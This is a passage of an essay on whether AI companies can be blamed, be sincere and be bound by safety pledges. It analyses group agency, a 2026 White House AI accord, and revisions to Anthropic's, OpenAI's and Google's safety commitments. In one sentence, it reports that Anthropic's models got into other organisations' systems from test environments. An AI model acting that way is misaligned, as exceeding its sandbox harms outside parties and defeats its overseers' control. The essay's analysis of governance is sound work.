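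Pettit defended corporate blame partly because it gives shareholders a reason to check managers. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, accept that it may have this effect but follow the legal scholar John Hasnas in calling it unjust collective punishment. Pettit also warned that without corporate blame, people would set up companies to escape blame themselves. Bhargava and Velasquez answer that anyone who did this would be to blame for it. Their answer is right about deliberate schemes, but the ferry company wasn't set up to escape blame.

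They add a dilemma. If the people who brought about a corporate act are to blame for it, the company has an excuse, because it can act only through its members and had no way to refuse them. They compare the company to a person whose brain a wicked neuroscientist has rewired. If none of those people is to blame, we still can't blame the company without first showing that it performed the act. Even if a company has beliefs and intentions of its own, that doesn't show that it performed the act.

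On French's account of decision structure, an act can be attributed to the company if employees decided on it through the company's procedures and in line with its policies. The comparison with the neuroscientist is unconvincing because companies often refuse their members. If an executive orders a release in breach of the framework, for example, the engineers may refuse to deploy the model without a signature from the safety team. A company couldn't resist all its members at once, just as a person couldn't resist every part of her own brain. The comparison does work for a company in which one person can override every procedure, and that person should then bear most of the blame.

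Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher of action, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form* (2017), he analyses what it means to say that several people did something together. "We lifted the piano" can mean that each of us lifted it in turn. It can also mean that there was one event, the piano's going up, to which each of us and nobody else contributed directly. On this second reading, the sentence refers only to people and an event, so it can be true without the group being a further agent.

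Ludwig extends this to institutions in his book *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017). To say that the US Supreme Court upheld segregation in 1896 is to say that there was one event, a ruling, and that the people who were then members of the court were its agents. Membership depends on rules that enough people accept. As Bratman, in his review of *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, reconstructs it, the case against institutional agents then goes like this:

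1. An individual acts intentionally only if she has a large web of connected beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. The same is true of any agent whatever.
3. Institutions have no such web. The mind of a committee, Ludwig writes, may be "quite empty except for a handful of thoughts".
4. Therefore institutions aren't agents, and talk of what they do is a way of talking about people.

*Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* treats cases like the voting paradox, in which a group decides something none of its members believes, as strong evidence that the group exists over and above its members. Ludwig replies that such cases use "find" in two senses. Each judge finds, as a matter of personal opinion, that the defendant didn't meet the conditions for guilt. The court officially finds him guilty through a procedure that no judge could carry out alone. Each judge intends that official result, because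 each agreed in advance that they would convict if a majority answered yes to each question. Similarly, B and C could both think a halt unnecessary and still intend the board to halt after its vote on the premises.

This seems a good answer to the claim that the paradox reveals an extra mind. *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), a later paper by Velasquez, also attributes the case for a separate corporate agent to confusing wholes with parts. Forty singers can fill a hall with a sound that none of them could make alone, but nobody infers from this that there is a forty-first singer.

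But Ludwig himself has trouble identifying who the people are. He suggests that the members of a corporation are its shareholders. Bratman points out that statements about what a corporation did would then not be directly about any manager who owns no shares. At Google, pension funds, or the people behind them, would count as agents of a model's release, but an engineer who had sold her stock would not. Ludwig also requires members to accept the institution's rules in a fairly strong sense, but some officials only want their pay.

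Bratman suggests that an institution's action could consist in what its people think and do together and still be the institution's. Philosophers commonly explain a person's action in a similar way, as a pattern of causes among her beliefs and intentions, without inferring that the person doesn't exist. Accepting this view of institutions would mean giving up the assumption that every agent needs a mind as rich as a human being's.

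Bratman's position seems the most reasonable, and judging a pledge doesn't require much more. List and Ludwig both distinguish a company's official decision from its directors' private opinions, and that is enough to say that a company made a pledge and broke it. They disagree about whether any blame remains once each individual has received their share. An assessor can leave that question open in most cases, as long as she doesn't end the inquiry at "the company did it".

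### When the chief executive means it

Birch, the imaginary developer whose managers sincerely want outside experts to test its models, shows why sincerity is difficult for companies. Suppose its chief executive signs the pledge and means it. The testers need six weeks, but the launch calendar leaves them two, the budget pays for half the work, and the heads of product lose their bonuses if a launch slips. The chief executive is sincere by Austin's standard, but the promise is Birch's, and the company's schedule, budget and bonuses make it hard to keep.

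The chief executive's sincere signature can commit Birch to a promise without making Birch sincere. In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), Jennifer Lackey argues that I can authorise someone to speak for me but not to believe for me. A company can therefore make a promise through its chief executive without acquiring the chief executive's beliefs. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, thinks it equally clear that nobody can intend on another's behalf.

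On the long-standing joint acceptance view, a group believes something if its members agree to accept it as the group's view. If that were right, and if intentions worked the same way, Birch would be sincere as soon as its board passed a resolution adopting the pledge. Lackey objects that a group shouldn't be able to avoid lying by voting to accept a claim its members know is false. Suppose that every director of a cigarette company knows that smoking causes cancer, and the board formally agrees to accept that smoking is safe. On the joint acceptance view, the company now believes that smoking is safe, so it isn't lying when it tells the public so.

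Schwengerer (2022) argues in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* that Lackey's cases aren't decisive. Lackey also raises the objection against accounts that derive a group's beliefs from votes on premises, since a group could switch voting rules until it got the belief it wanted. A review of *The Epistemology of Groups* replies that a group can't choose its beliefs this way if its charter fixes the voting rule and its members vote according to their real opinions. The reply is fair, and it suggests that a company's stated view deserves more trust when the company can't easily change how it forms its views.

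Lackey's own account ties a group's beliefs to its operative members, roughly those whose views count in its decisions. A group believes something if a significant percentage of these members believe it and their grounds, taken together, are not substantively incoherent. For Birch, the operative members surely include whoever controls the money, the computing power and the launch dates. If most of them know that six weeks of testing can't be done in two, Birch believes it will not keep the promise it has just made, which is close to insincerity regardless of what the chief executive hopes.

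This isn't yet a lie, because Lackey thinks a liar must also intend to deceive, and perhaps nobody at Birch does. Hyska imagines a drug company's spokesperson who is asked, without warning, whether a slow-release opioid is safe when crushed. The spokesperson guesses that it is. The directors know from confidential tests that it isn't, but they don't learn of her answer until later. The company has told the public something false that it doesn't believe, but neither the spokesperson nor the directors meant to deceive anyone. If one executive had kept the spokesperson ignorant so that she would mislead the public, the public would call it a corporate lie. But if a company intends only what most of its leading members intend, the company still hasn't lied. Hyska argues that Lackey can't easily avoid this result by allowing that a company can intend what few of its members intend, because that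 would conflict with Lackey's own principle about what people can do on one another's behalf.

Similarly, a press officer at an AI developer may announce that a model passed its safety tests without having seen the results. The useful question is who decided what the press officer would see.

Companies can also be wrong about their own beliefs. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold a view but each thinks they are in the minority. Hyska points out that on Lackey's account, such a group believes one thing and may think it believes another. If most of Birch's managers doubt that the company will ever delay a launch, but each assumes the others are confident, then Birch's pledge is hollow and nobody at Birch knows it. Its chief executive might learn more from an anonymous staff survey than from a meeting.

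Managers may also support a pledge for incompatible reasons. Lackey describes a university department that unanimously wants to hire a candidate, though half its members think she is excellent and the other half think she is terrible and want to ruin the department. Such a group has no settled way of responding to news about her. A developer could be half Alder and half Cedar, with some executives backing the pledge because they fear biological weapons and others because they hope to head off a law. They will agree until legislators drop the bill. People often support a policy for different but compatible reasons, which needn't weaken it, but a pledge is fragile if half its supporters would abandon it on news that leaves the danger unchanged.

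There may be no single correct account of what a group believes, as *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) argues. When a company makes a pledge, though, we ask what it believes in order to predict and judge its conduct, which favours looking for whatever in the company steers that conduct. A resolution that changes no budget, bonus or launch date isn't working as an intention. On that view, Birch is not sincere for now, even though its chief executive is.

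A company cannot rewrite its budget on the day it signs a pledge, so the first budget and bonus plan after the signing are better evidence of its sincerity than those in force on the day. If the chief executive has the power to change them and doesn't, his or her own sincerity is also in question, because people who intend an end normally take the steps they know to be necessary for it. A chief executive who lacks that power should have found that out before making the promise, or said so when making it.

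### What managers owe the owners

Birch's incentives have a respectable defence. In a 1970 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that a company's managers are employees of its owners and have a duty to run the business as the owners wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. On this view, a manager who gives up profit for a social cause is spending other people's money. He is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to use the proceeds, though nobody elected him. A chief executive who delays a profitable model out of private conscience would be a clear example.

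Like Velasquez, Friedman thought that responsibility properly belongs to people. He also thought that many supposedly responsible acts were simply good business, and he called describing them as social responsibility "hypocritical window-dressing". On his view, Cedar does nothing wrong in testing its models for the sake of a customer, but it shouldn't claim to be acting from conscience.

Friedman's argument is a much weaker defence of breaking a pledge than of refusing to make one. Ordinary ethical custom includes keeping one's word and not deceiving people, so a manager who breaks a public promise for the sake of profit exceeds the limits Friedman set. His premise about what owners want is also only a generalisation, since some would accept a lower return for a lower chance of catastrophe, especially one that might harm them. His comparison with taxes can also be used against a developer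 that releases a dangerous model, because it imposes a risk on people who never agreed to bear it and will receive none of the profit.

Packard, Mendenhall and Terjesen (2025), in *When is CSR Theft*, go further than Friedman and argue that corporate social responsibility in its modern form amounts to theft from at least some of a firm's stakeholders. They argue that because people disagree about moral values, a company that spends on one set of values wrongs those who hold another. This argument has some force against a company that takes up a controversial cause after investors have bought shares, but little against a safety commitment that was already public when they bought them.

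*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* rejects a popular answer to Friedman, that responsible conduct is profitable in the long run and so managers never have to choose between responsibility and profit. It cites evidence collected by the management scholar Henry Mintzberg that the most profitable corporations put the least emphasis on social responsibility. Even if the evidence showed the opposite, this answer would be a poor basis for a pledge to halt a model, because people want such a pledge for the occasions when keeping it isn't profitable.

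Some developers have tried to remove the conflict by changing their legal form. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose founding document names a public benefit it will pursue alongside profit. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI reorganised its business as one in October 2025. Delaware law, which governs both, requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. This largely answers the complaint about other people's money, since anyone who buys shares knows the directors may put safety ahead of some profit.

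The law far more clearly permits directors of a public benefit corporation to sacrifice profit than requires them to. It doesn't specify how much weight they must give each interest, and it protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance the interests, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The named benefit can also be very broad. Anthropic's is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, which could be used to justify releasing a model about as well as withholding it. Directors therefore can't claim that the law forced them to put profit first, but their company's status is no evidence that they will do otherwise.

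### Who answers for which failure

List names three kinds of role in which individuals can share responsibility for what a company does, if they play them knowingly and voluntarily. Managers and officials carry out its decisions, directors and owners authorise them, and founders and policy-makers design the organisation that produces them. These roles are a better guide to responsibility than whose vote or signature made the difference. If a board of nine votes seven to two for a reckless release, no director's vote was decisive, and each of the seven could say that the result would have been the same without him. A better criterion, which List takes from the theory of causation, is whether someone's act was a necessary part of some set of acts sufficient for the result. Any five of the seven votes would have been enough, with each of the five needed, so all seven directors count as contributors.

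To judge the company's share of responsibility, it helps to imagine a different person in the same job, with the same information, budget and incentives. If most competent people would have done the same thing, replacing the culprit won't prevent a repetition, and something in the organisation needs to change. But a manager who knew that the tests were unfinished and could have said so can still be to blame, even if most others would also have kept quiet.

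| Failure | The company's part | The individuals' part |
|---|---|---|
| An executive orders a release against a clear test result | It had no check on the executive, or didn't use it | The executive, and anyone who knowingly helped |
| Testers find a danger but the result reaches nobody who can act | It had no route for the warning | Whoever designed the process or knew of the gap and left it |
| The budget makes the promised tests impossible | It promised what it hadn't provided for | Those who approved the budget knowing of the pledge |
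| The board accepts the framework's conditions and releases the model anyway | It broke its own rule | The directors who voted for release |
| A spokesperson unknowingly misreports a test | It misled the public | Whoever kept the spokesperson uninformed |

Companies have an interest in blurring the line between their own responsibility and that of their employees. After regulators discovered that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests between 2008 and 2015, the company attributed the deception to "a couple of software engineers". National Semiconductor, which had failed to test chips that it sold to the US Defense Department, instead accepted complete responsibility as a company and denied that any employee deserved blame. Hyska, who takes both cases from Lackey, compares the second tactic to a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that conducts electricity around its surface and leaves whatever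 is inside untouched.

Garrett (1989) noticed the appeal of the second tactic. Some philosophers hold that a company's responsibility sometimes can't be redistributed to individuals even in principle. If they are right, critics can legitimately direct their anger at the company while its managers are innocent. This suits both sides so well that the view deserves suspicion. List's argument shows only that the individual shares of responsibility needn't add up to the company's, and it gives no reason to think that they are zero.

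For an AI developer, scapegoating might mean dismissing the engineer who skipped a test while keeping the schedule that left no time for it. Shielding might mean apologising for "process failures" without saying who approved the process. The remedy is to ask, in the first case, what the company changed after the dismissal and, in the second, who made the decisions it apologised for.

A badly organised company might still escape responsibility. If it has no procedure for judging whether a release is wrong, it doesn't meet List and Pettit's conditions for being held responsible, which would seem to excuse the worst companies. List proposes to deal with this by requiring powerful organisations in high-stakes settings to show that they meet the conditions before they receive a licence to operate. He observes that, under such a rule, a ferry company that didn't meet the conditions should never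 have been running ferries.

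## What makes a pledge binding, and when it may be changed

AI developers can break their promises, but much of what they publish may not amount to a promise. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a useful case because it has no legal force, but President Trump called it "morally binding."

### The Accord of September 2026

Elon Musk signed for xAI on 29 September, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, all chief executives, also signed, as did Trump. *AISN #83* notes that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

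The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes much of the text. A company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop them from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
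2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the accord's wording on hacking with four recent cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and with similar disclosures by OpenAI and Meta. The companies that signed also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. They acknowledged that legislators might one day turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

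The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and carries no penalty. None of its four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or to hold back a model until a problem is fixed. Basu reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks, however, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Trump went further, describing the document as "almost like a constitution" (Political Wire, *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal*, 2026). The comparison is poor because a constitution usually gives somebody other than the officials it binds the power to rule that they have broken it, whereas the Accord's auditors report to the company's own board.

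A pledge can be morally binding even if there is no penalty for breaking it, as promises between friends are. Whether the companies are bound depends on whether they made a promise, and to whom.

### Promises, intentions and predictions

Developers' statements about the future can be predictions, declared intentions or promises, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains all three. The company makes a prediction when it writes that it expects its protections against known chemical and biological weapons to keep meeting its own recommended standard, "although we cannot make guarantees". It declares intentions in its safety roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It also undertakes to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which most readers would take as a promise.

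The difference matters when what a developer said would happen doesn't. Suppose Birch tells a university laboratory in January that its next model will probably be ready in June. If the model is late, Birch was mistaken and owes the laboratory little. If Birch also says it plans to give the laboratory early access, it may change its mind, but it should say so promptly because the laboratory may be making plans. If Birch instead promises early access and asks the laboratory to keep two researchers free for the work, the laboratory becomes a promisee, the party to whom a promise is owed. Birch has invited the laboratory to rely on the promise, and only the laboratory can release Birch from it.

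The philosopher T. M. Scanlon tried to explain why a promise has this effect. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) he argued that breaking a promise is wrong because of the expectations the promiser has deliberately created. Slightly simplified, A must do X for B if:

1. A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do X unless B agrees otherwise.
2. A knows that B wants to be assured of this.
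3. A acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to believe that B now has it.
4. A and B both know all of this about each other.

On Scanlon's account, someone who makes a promise must keep it unless the recipient consents to release them or some special justification applies. Scanlon also recognised weaker duties to take care not to mislead people about what one will do, and to protect them from loss if one has misled them. A timely warning can often discharge these weaker duties, but it can't discharge a promise, because the recipient wanted to be sure that the promised act would happen. So a developer that announces a change of policy well in advance has done enough if it had only declared an intention, but may not have done enough if it had promised.

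Scanlon's account seems to imply, awkwardly, that a company's pledges bind it less when the public trusts it less. If nobody believes Dogwood's pledge, Dogwood has given nobody any assurance. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace (2003) raised a related worry that the account is circular. B often expects A to do X only because A is obligated to do it, but on Scanlon's account A is obligated only because B has been given reason to expect it. Scanlon's defenders can answer that assurance may have other sources. If Alder has already booked outside testers and left six weeks for them in its launch calendar, people have reason to expect the tests even without an obligation.

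Joseph Raz gives a rival account in "Promises and Obligations" (1977), which holds that to promise is to communicate an intention to place oneself under an obligation by that very communication. Dogwood is therefore bound even if nobody believes its promise. Raz also thinks an obligation changes which reasons the promiser may act on. Before Alder promised to delay a model until testers had finished, the revenue from an early launch was a reason to launch early. After the promise, Alder may no longer act on that reason, however large the revenue, although it may still act on others, such as news that the delay is endangering somebody. Raz explains less well why declaring that one is bound should make it so. He answers that people benefit from being able to form special ties with one another, which is true, but this answer barely addresses the particular person whom a broken promise lets down.

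In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume treated promising as a human invention that lets people without any special affection for each other cooperate. In his example, one farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Each needs the other's help, but neither trusts the other to return it, so both lose their harvests. A promise solves the problem because whoever makes it "subjects himself to the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails to keep it. Hume thought this self-interest came first, and a moral sentiment in favour of keeping promises was later added to it.

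The Accord fits Raz's account best. The signatories committed themselves whether or not a law followed, and they did so in a public ceremony, which looks like communicating an intention to be bound. On Scanlon's account the Accord is probably binding too, at least towards an administration that wanted the assurance and took credit for getting it. It fits Hume's account worst, because companies lose trust only if their breaches become known, and under the four layers the findings go to the board and not to the public.

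Trump's phrase can therefore be true, but the obligation is modest. A company keeps its word if it sets up the four layers and fixes what its auditor finds, even if it then releases a dangerous model that the auditor failed to catch. It is also unclear who could release a company from the Accord. If the companies made the promise to the president, he can release all six himself. If they made it to one another, they can release each other at one of their regular meetings. If they made it to the public, nobody can release them, but no particular person is entitled to complain if they break it.

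### Who could release a developer from its safety framework

Safety frameworks have the same difficulty, because a developer usually publishes one on its website and addresses it to no one.

Governments have the best claim to be promisees. The companies that signed at Seoul in 2024, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the British and South Korean governments that they would halt dangerous models. A company can't cancel that promise by rewriting its own framework, but it can get around it because the Seoul text left each company to set its own thresholds. Legislators have also relied on the frameworks, which served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. A legislator who settled for a light law because developers had promised to halt dangerous projects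 loses something when a developer withdraws that promise.

Employees may have an even clearer claim in some cases. In spring 2018, thousands of Google's staff signed a letter asking the company to adopt a policy of never building technology for war. That June, Google published its principles, including the ban on weapons. The ban was narrower than the letter had requested, but the case fits Scanlon's conditions very closely, because the staff asked for an assurance, the chief executive gave one, and some of them presumably stayed in their jobs as a result.

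A developer's customers may rely on its framework when they choose a supplier, but they can at least switch suppliers if it changes. Rivals may have relied on it when they adopted their own frameworks, but few would object to a change that let them move faster.

The public is the hardest case because it bears most of the risk, yet most people have never read a safety framework. They can hardly be said to have received an assurance they haven't heard of. But they also have a claim, independent of any promise, not to be exposed to serious danger without good justification. Someone who takes back a promise to drive sober still may not drive drunk. Likewise, a developer that withdraws its pledge to halt a dangerous model still has to justify releasing the model, and amending the policy does not help justify the release.

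No developer can ask the whole public for consent, so requiring it would make a framework unchangeable. That would be a mistake, given how much the technology has changed since 2023. Developers therefore need a procedure that can substitute for the promisee's consent. Anthropic's policy is the best case to study because the company has revised it most often and documented the revisions most fully.

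### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The original Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more powerful models, or delaying their release, whenever it became able to build them before it could meet the safety procedures they required. The one exception was that Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening these restrictions, after consulting governments, if a clearly reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe.

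Version 2.0, published in October 2024, kept the commitment but allowed more flexibility in how to meet it. Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a general case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. It also extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had made teams rush their tests. When it published the new version, Anthropic disclosed several lapses, including a recent round of evaluations that it had finished three days late.

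Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it had built models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed its standard for protecting model weights. The standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came mainly from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. The argument is plausible, but eight days later the company announced that it had activated safeguards under the same standard. Relaxing the standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion, even if the reasons were good.

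Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with the central promise, "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (24 February 2026) removed it. The policy now has two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and one for what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

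The columns differ most on the most powerful models, those that could automate AI research itself or greatly speed it up. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even groups backed by leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to complete some ambitious security research projects, keep thorough logs of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically and report on its progress.

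Version 3.0 also introduced the risk reports and a requirement that outside reviewers examine a report if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important material from the public version. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with a say in choosing Anthropic's directors, must both approve. Roughly once a year, a third party is to check whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether the results were safe.

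Four more versions had appeared by July 2026. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Some other changes are less welcome. In February, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support. Since May, it has covered models that can replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that greatly helped such a team without replacing the specialist might therefore have met the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic says the revision better tracks the threat that concerns it.

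Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) narrowed a promise to the company's staff. In February, Anthropic had promised to share complete risk reports with all employees who hold ordinary clearance. It now promises the complete version to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest. Anthropic says it made the change because the company is growing and some of the information is highly sensitive.

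### The case for the rewrite and the case against

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the unilateral promise was that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes the remark and reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

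Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, offers a different defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected people to be upset that the company was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

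Lawyers call a promise illusory if the person making it is free to change their mind. On the most charitable reading, a company with a revisable framework promises to follow the current text for as long as it stands, and to change it only through the stated procedure. These promises are worth having because they rule out quiet exceptions, but they don't assure anyone that the company will still have the same rule in three years.

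Karnofsky also concedes, however, that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had irrevocably bound itself. On Scanlon's account, speakers are answerable for the expectations they knowingly encourage, even if the footnotes qualify them. In the first sentence of its policy, Anthropic summed it up as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards, and it described the 2024 revision in similar words. If Anthropic knew that readers thought the commitment was firmer than it was, it should have corrected them earlier.

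GovAI thought that, on balance, it was better for a company to be open about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow in practice. In a well-known example by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he agrees to do it, he will never write the review. Jackson and Pargetter conclude that he should decline so that somebody else can write it. That seems right as advice, but it doesn't excuse the professor, who could write the review if he chose. In the same way, a developer that expects to break its pledge is right to warn people, and they are entitled to ask why it expects to break it.

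*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that in October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed the abandonment of unilateral commitments among his complaints against Anthropic. Amodei replied publicly that the company had needed the flexibility. He also explained the theory behind much of what Anthropic does, which is that it can raise standards across the industry by building AI responsibly, and that this works far better if it is at the frontier.

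The theory may be correct, but it would count against any pause worth promising, because any such pause would risk the company's place at the frontier. If keeping that place is a sufficient reason not to pause, the company already had that reason in 2023, when it promised to pause. Calvin's list also included Anthropic's comment after the Accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Taken literally, this would mean that Anthropic could never keep a promise that required it to fall behind. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the comment better.

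### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A developer can avoid breaking a promise by making it depend on what its rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2026 policy also makes the company's conduct depend on its rivals', but in a very different way.

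| Policy | The clause applies if | What the developer may or must do | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, within limits | Safeguards stay |
| Anthropic, 2026: in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Must delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | No duty to delay |
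| Anthropic, 2026: careful rivals | Strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument | Must delay until it matches them | No duty to delay |

The last column matters most. OpenAI starts with a duty and needs evidence to be released from it, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay unless there is good evidence about its competitors. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation has arisen and will have to use its judgement. Because developers guard their plans, the evidence will usually be unclear, so the starting point could decide more cases than anything else in either clause. OpenAI's clause has a weakness too, because OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

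Anthropic's clauses also leave a gap. If Anthropic were tied with one careless rival, neither duty to delay would apply, because it wouldn't be in the lead and its competitors wouldn't all be careful. This is the kind of race that people most feared when they asked for promises to pause. Under a third clause, Anthropic will make a significant effort to adopt a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it need not delay while doing so. Since April 2026 it has added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This commits it only to considering a pause, and Anthropic describes the addition as a clarification that changes nothing of substance.

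If two companies each promise to be careful as long as the other is, both keep their word whether they are both careful or both careless. Such promises can sustain caution once both companies are careful, because neither has to fear that the other will exploit its restraint. But they can't get two careless companies to change unless one goes first or an outside body, such as a regulator, moves both at the same time.

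### Whether a change of circumstances ends a promise

Google's weapons pledge had no such condition. The 2018 announcement did mention a willingness to adapt as the company learned, but the list of applications that Google would not pursue contained no exception for what other companies or countries did. When Google removed the ban in February 2025, it argued that democracies should lead the global competition in AI. Behind this, and behind some defences of Anthropic's rewrite, there seems to be a common argument:

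1. A promise lapses when a circumstance on which it depended no longer holds.
2. The developer's promise depended on its rivals' showing similar restraint.
3. The rivals are not showing it.
4. Therefore the promise has lapsed, and the developer needs nobody's permission to drop it.

Premise 1 is true in some form. If I promise to drive you to a concert and the band cancels, I needn't drive you to an empty hall. But we both assumed the concert would happen, and an assumption I kept to myself wouldn't have released me. International law is stricter. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state can cite a change of circumstances to withdraw from a treaty only if the change is fundamental and the parties did not foresee it. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what the state still has to do.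 The state also cannot rely on a change that it caused by its own breach. Treaties are not safety frameworks, but these conditions reflect centuries of experience with parties that no longer wanted to keep their promises.

Premise 2 fails because both companies could foresee competition when they made their pledges. Google had strong competitors in 2018 and knew that the Pentagon could hire someone else if it turned down military work. When Anthropic published its policy in 2023, OpenAI had already released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The policy's exception for a reckless actor shows that Anthropic had considered what others might do and decided that only an extreme case would release it from its pledge. A promise to halt is useful mainly when halting would help a competitor.

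A developer might answer that it foresaw competition but expected governments to have regulated all developers by now. That is a better argument, since much of the hope in 2023 rested on regulation. But the White House pledges of that year were to last until such regulation arrived, and on those terms a pledge remains binding while there is no regulation.

Premise 3 is partly a question of fact, and the facts differ for Google and Anthropic. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Meta had opened their models to military uses, so Google could fairly say that others weren't holding back. Anthropic conceded in its policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones push on, "has not yet arisen". Circumstances had even improved in one respect, since GovAI counts eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's.

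Anthropic had a better reason than Google to make its pledge depend on its rivals' behaviour, though it had weaker evidence that they had misbehaved. Google's pledge concerned what Google would do with its own engineers' work, so it could keep that pledge even if every rival built weapons. Anthropic's pledge was meant to keep the risk of catastrophe down, and other companies could defeat that purpose even if Anthropic did nothing wrong.

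Even where all three premises hold, the conclusion is too strong. Anthropic's argument that a lone pause could make the world less safe is an argument for overriding a promise, and an overridden promise still creates obligations. W. D. Ross, who made the distinction between overriding a promise and cancelling it familiar in *The Right and the Good* (1930), thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to help accident victims still owes the promisee something. A developer in that position would owe the people who relied on its promise an explanation, and as much of the original restraint as the emergency allowed. Anthropic's October 2024 policy came close to this. If a rival crossed a threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its own, but it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The critics' best question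 is why that exception was no longer enough. Part of Anthropic's answer is that it came to find fixed lists of required safeguards too rigid. That is a reason to rewrite the lists, but it has little to do with whether the company should stop when it can't make a model safe.

Raz argues that a promise rules out certain reasons, so an assessor should ask whether the developer's reason for a change is one that the promise was meant to exclude. This test is more useful than asking whether circumstances have changed, because they always have. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval because hurried tests were worse, and the commitment to test was never meant to exclude that reason. A promise to halt was meant to exclude the fear of losing ground to competitors. Google's promise not to build weapons was meant to exclude the attractions of building them, and strategic competition has always been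 one of the main ones.

### How to revise a commitment honestly

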